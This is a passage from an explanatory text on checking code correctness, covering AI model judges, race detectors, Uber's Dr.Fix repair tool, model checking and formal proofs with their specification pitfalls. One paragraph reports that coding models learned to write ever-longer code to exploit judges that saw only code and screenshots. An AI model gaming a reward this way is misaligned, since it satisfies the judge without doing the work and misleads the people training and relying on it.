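Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions, after removing problems whose tests were unusable. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the faulty functions. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and some of its apparent mistakes may come from defects in the remaining tests.

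Newer results suggest that a judge can be good on average and still be unreliable about a particular program. *The Verification Horizon* describes judges that used a checklist to score web pages from their code and screenshots. Their rankings of eight models over 671 tasks closely matched those of human raters (a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91), but they agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of comparisons between two pages. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes many of the errors in a ranking, but a reward has to be right about each page the model writes.

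Models also learned to write longer and longer code to exploit judges that looked only at the code and screenshots. The Qwen team solved this by testing the page in a browser. One AI model plans clicks and other actions, the browser carries them out, and a second model judges the recording along with the code. This judge didn't encourage longer code. When the team used it to pick the best of four attempts for further training, the coding model's score on a benchmark with human raters rose from 78 to 84. Like volunteers who run code in an arena, though, the judge will miss defects that the planned actions don't trigger.

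### Race detectors and model checkers

For concurrent code, even a good test input isn't enough, because each run tests only one interleaving of the threads. Suppose a race condition causes a failure in one run in 1,000. If the runs are independent, 100 runs have a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰), and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Runs on the same lightly loaded computer may not be independent, since the threads may run in nearly the same order every time.

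A dynamic race detector, like the one Uber uses, monitors how threads access memory during each run, so it can report a data race even if the program gave the right answer.

One common race detector design counts each thread's steps and records, for each thread, which of the other threads' steps must already have happened. Suppose thread A changes `count` at its step 5, and thread B then reads `count`. If the program's locks and signals guarantee only that A's first two steps come before B's read, the detector reports a race, because the read could have happened before step 5. If A released a lock after step 5 and B then took the same lock before reading, the detector updates B's record to include step 5 and reports no race.

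With a race detector, the reader no longer has to notice that two distant lines touch the same data. But even in code that runs, the detector can miss a race when the threads happen to use an unrelated lock in an order that makes the accesses look safe. This is one way an old race can turn up in a later run. The detector also wouldn't report the ticket bug, because threads hold the lock whenever they access `left`.

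Somebody still has to fix the races that the detector finds. At Uber, this took developers 11 days on average. Dr.Fix, a tool used there, collects the relevant code through program analysis and uses an AI model to write a fix. Behrang and colleagues report that over 18 months it produced fixes for 224 of 404 races (55%). Developers accepted 193 of these fixes after review, which covers 48% of all the races. This saves substantial work, but accepting a fix still depends on a reviewer's judgment. Running the detector again can show that the reported race no longer appears, but not that the new code does what it should.

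A model checker covers interleavings that a test run might never produce. It starts from the program's initial state, works out every state that could come next, and continues from each of those until it finds no new ones. In every state it checks a condition that somebody has written, such as "the number of tickets left is never negative". If the condition fails, the checker prints the steps that led to that state.

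Checking each state takes less work than tracing each interleaving because many interleavings pass through the same states. In Ben-Ari's puzzle, two threads each increment a counter ten times, which gives about 138 billion interleavings of loads and stores. A state consists of each thread's position, the value each thread has loaded, and the counter. Each of these five numbers has at most 21 possible values, so there are at most 21⁵, or about 4 million, states. A computer can check them all quickly and confirm that the counter can end at 2 but no lower.

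The number of states still grows fast. With a third thread, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 8.6 billion. Engineers therefore usually check a simplified design with a few threads, as Amazon's did when they found the 35-step defect in DynamoDB. The simplification can leave out the cause of a failure. For example, a model in which every write reaches memory immediately will never produce the two zeros that real processors do. The finished code may also differ from the design.

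### Proving that code is correct

A proof can cover every input and every interleaving, including ones that no test or search could reach. In formal verification, software checks each step of the proof, so it rejects a plausible but wrong argument like the one that gave 10 as the counter's minimum. This holds whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. A successful check can also serve as a verifiable reward.

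No tool can decide for every program whether it meets its specification. Rice's theorem, which *The Verification Horizon* cites, rules this out for any non-trivial question about what programs do. For difficult programs, a person or an AI model therefore has to supply parts of the proof, such as the invariants.

People then have to judge the specification instead of the code. Suppose the specification only requires a sorting function to return a list in which no number is greater than the next. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will accept it. The specification also has to require that the result contains the same numbers as the original list, each the same number of times. Leaving that out is an error of omission, much like the missing check in `average`.

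If a specification is too strict, the proof fails for a correct program, and somebody will probably investigate. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice because the proof can succeed even if the program is wrong. The AI-written assertion about close numbers has both faults, so a proof would fail for a correct function and succeed for one that always returns `False`.

A specification is often shorter than the code, and a reader can test it by asking whether it would allow an obviously wrong result, such as an empty list. But even short specifications can be hard to judge. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people were poor at telling which assertions were incorrect, even though each was only a line or two long.

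A proof also depends on how the tool represents the computer. If it treats whole numbers as unlimited, it will accept the faulty midpoint calculation in Bloch's binary search. If it uses 32-bit numbers, it will require a proof that `low + high` fits, which will fail without anyone having to think of a list with a billion items. The MD5 flaw would be harder to catch this way, because if the specification requires scrambling passwords with MD5, a program that does so is correct and the proof will succeed.
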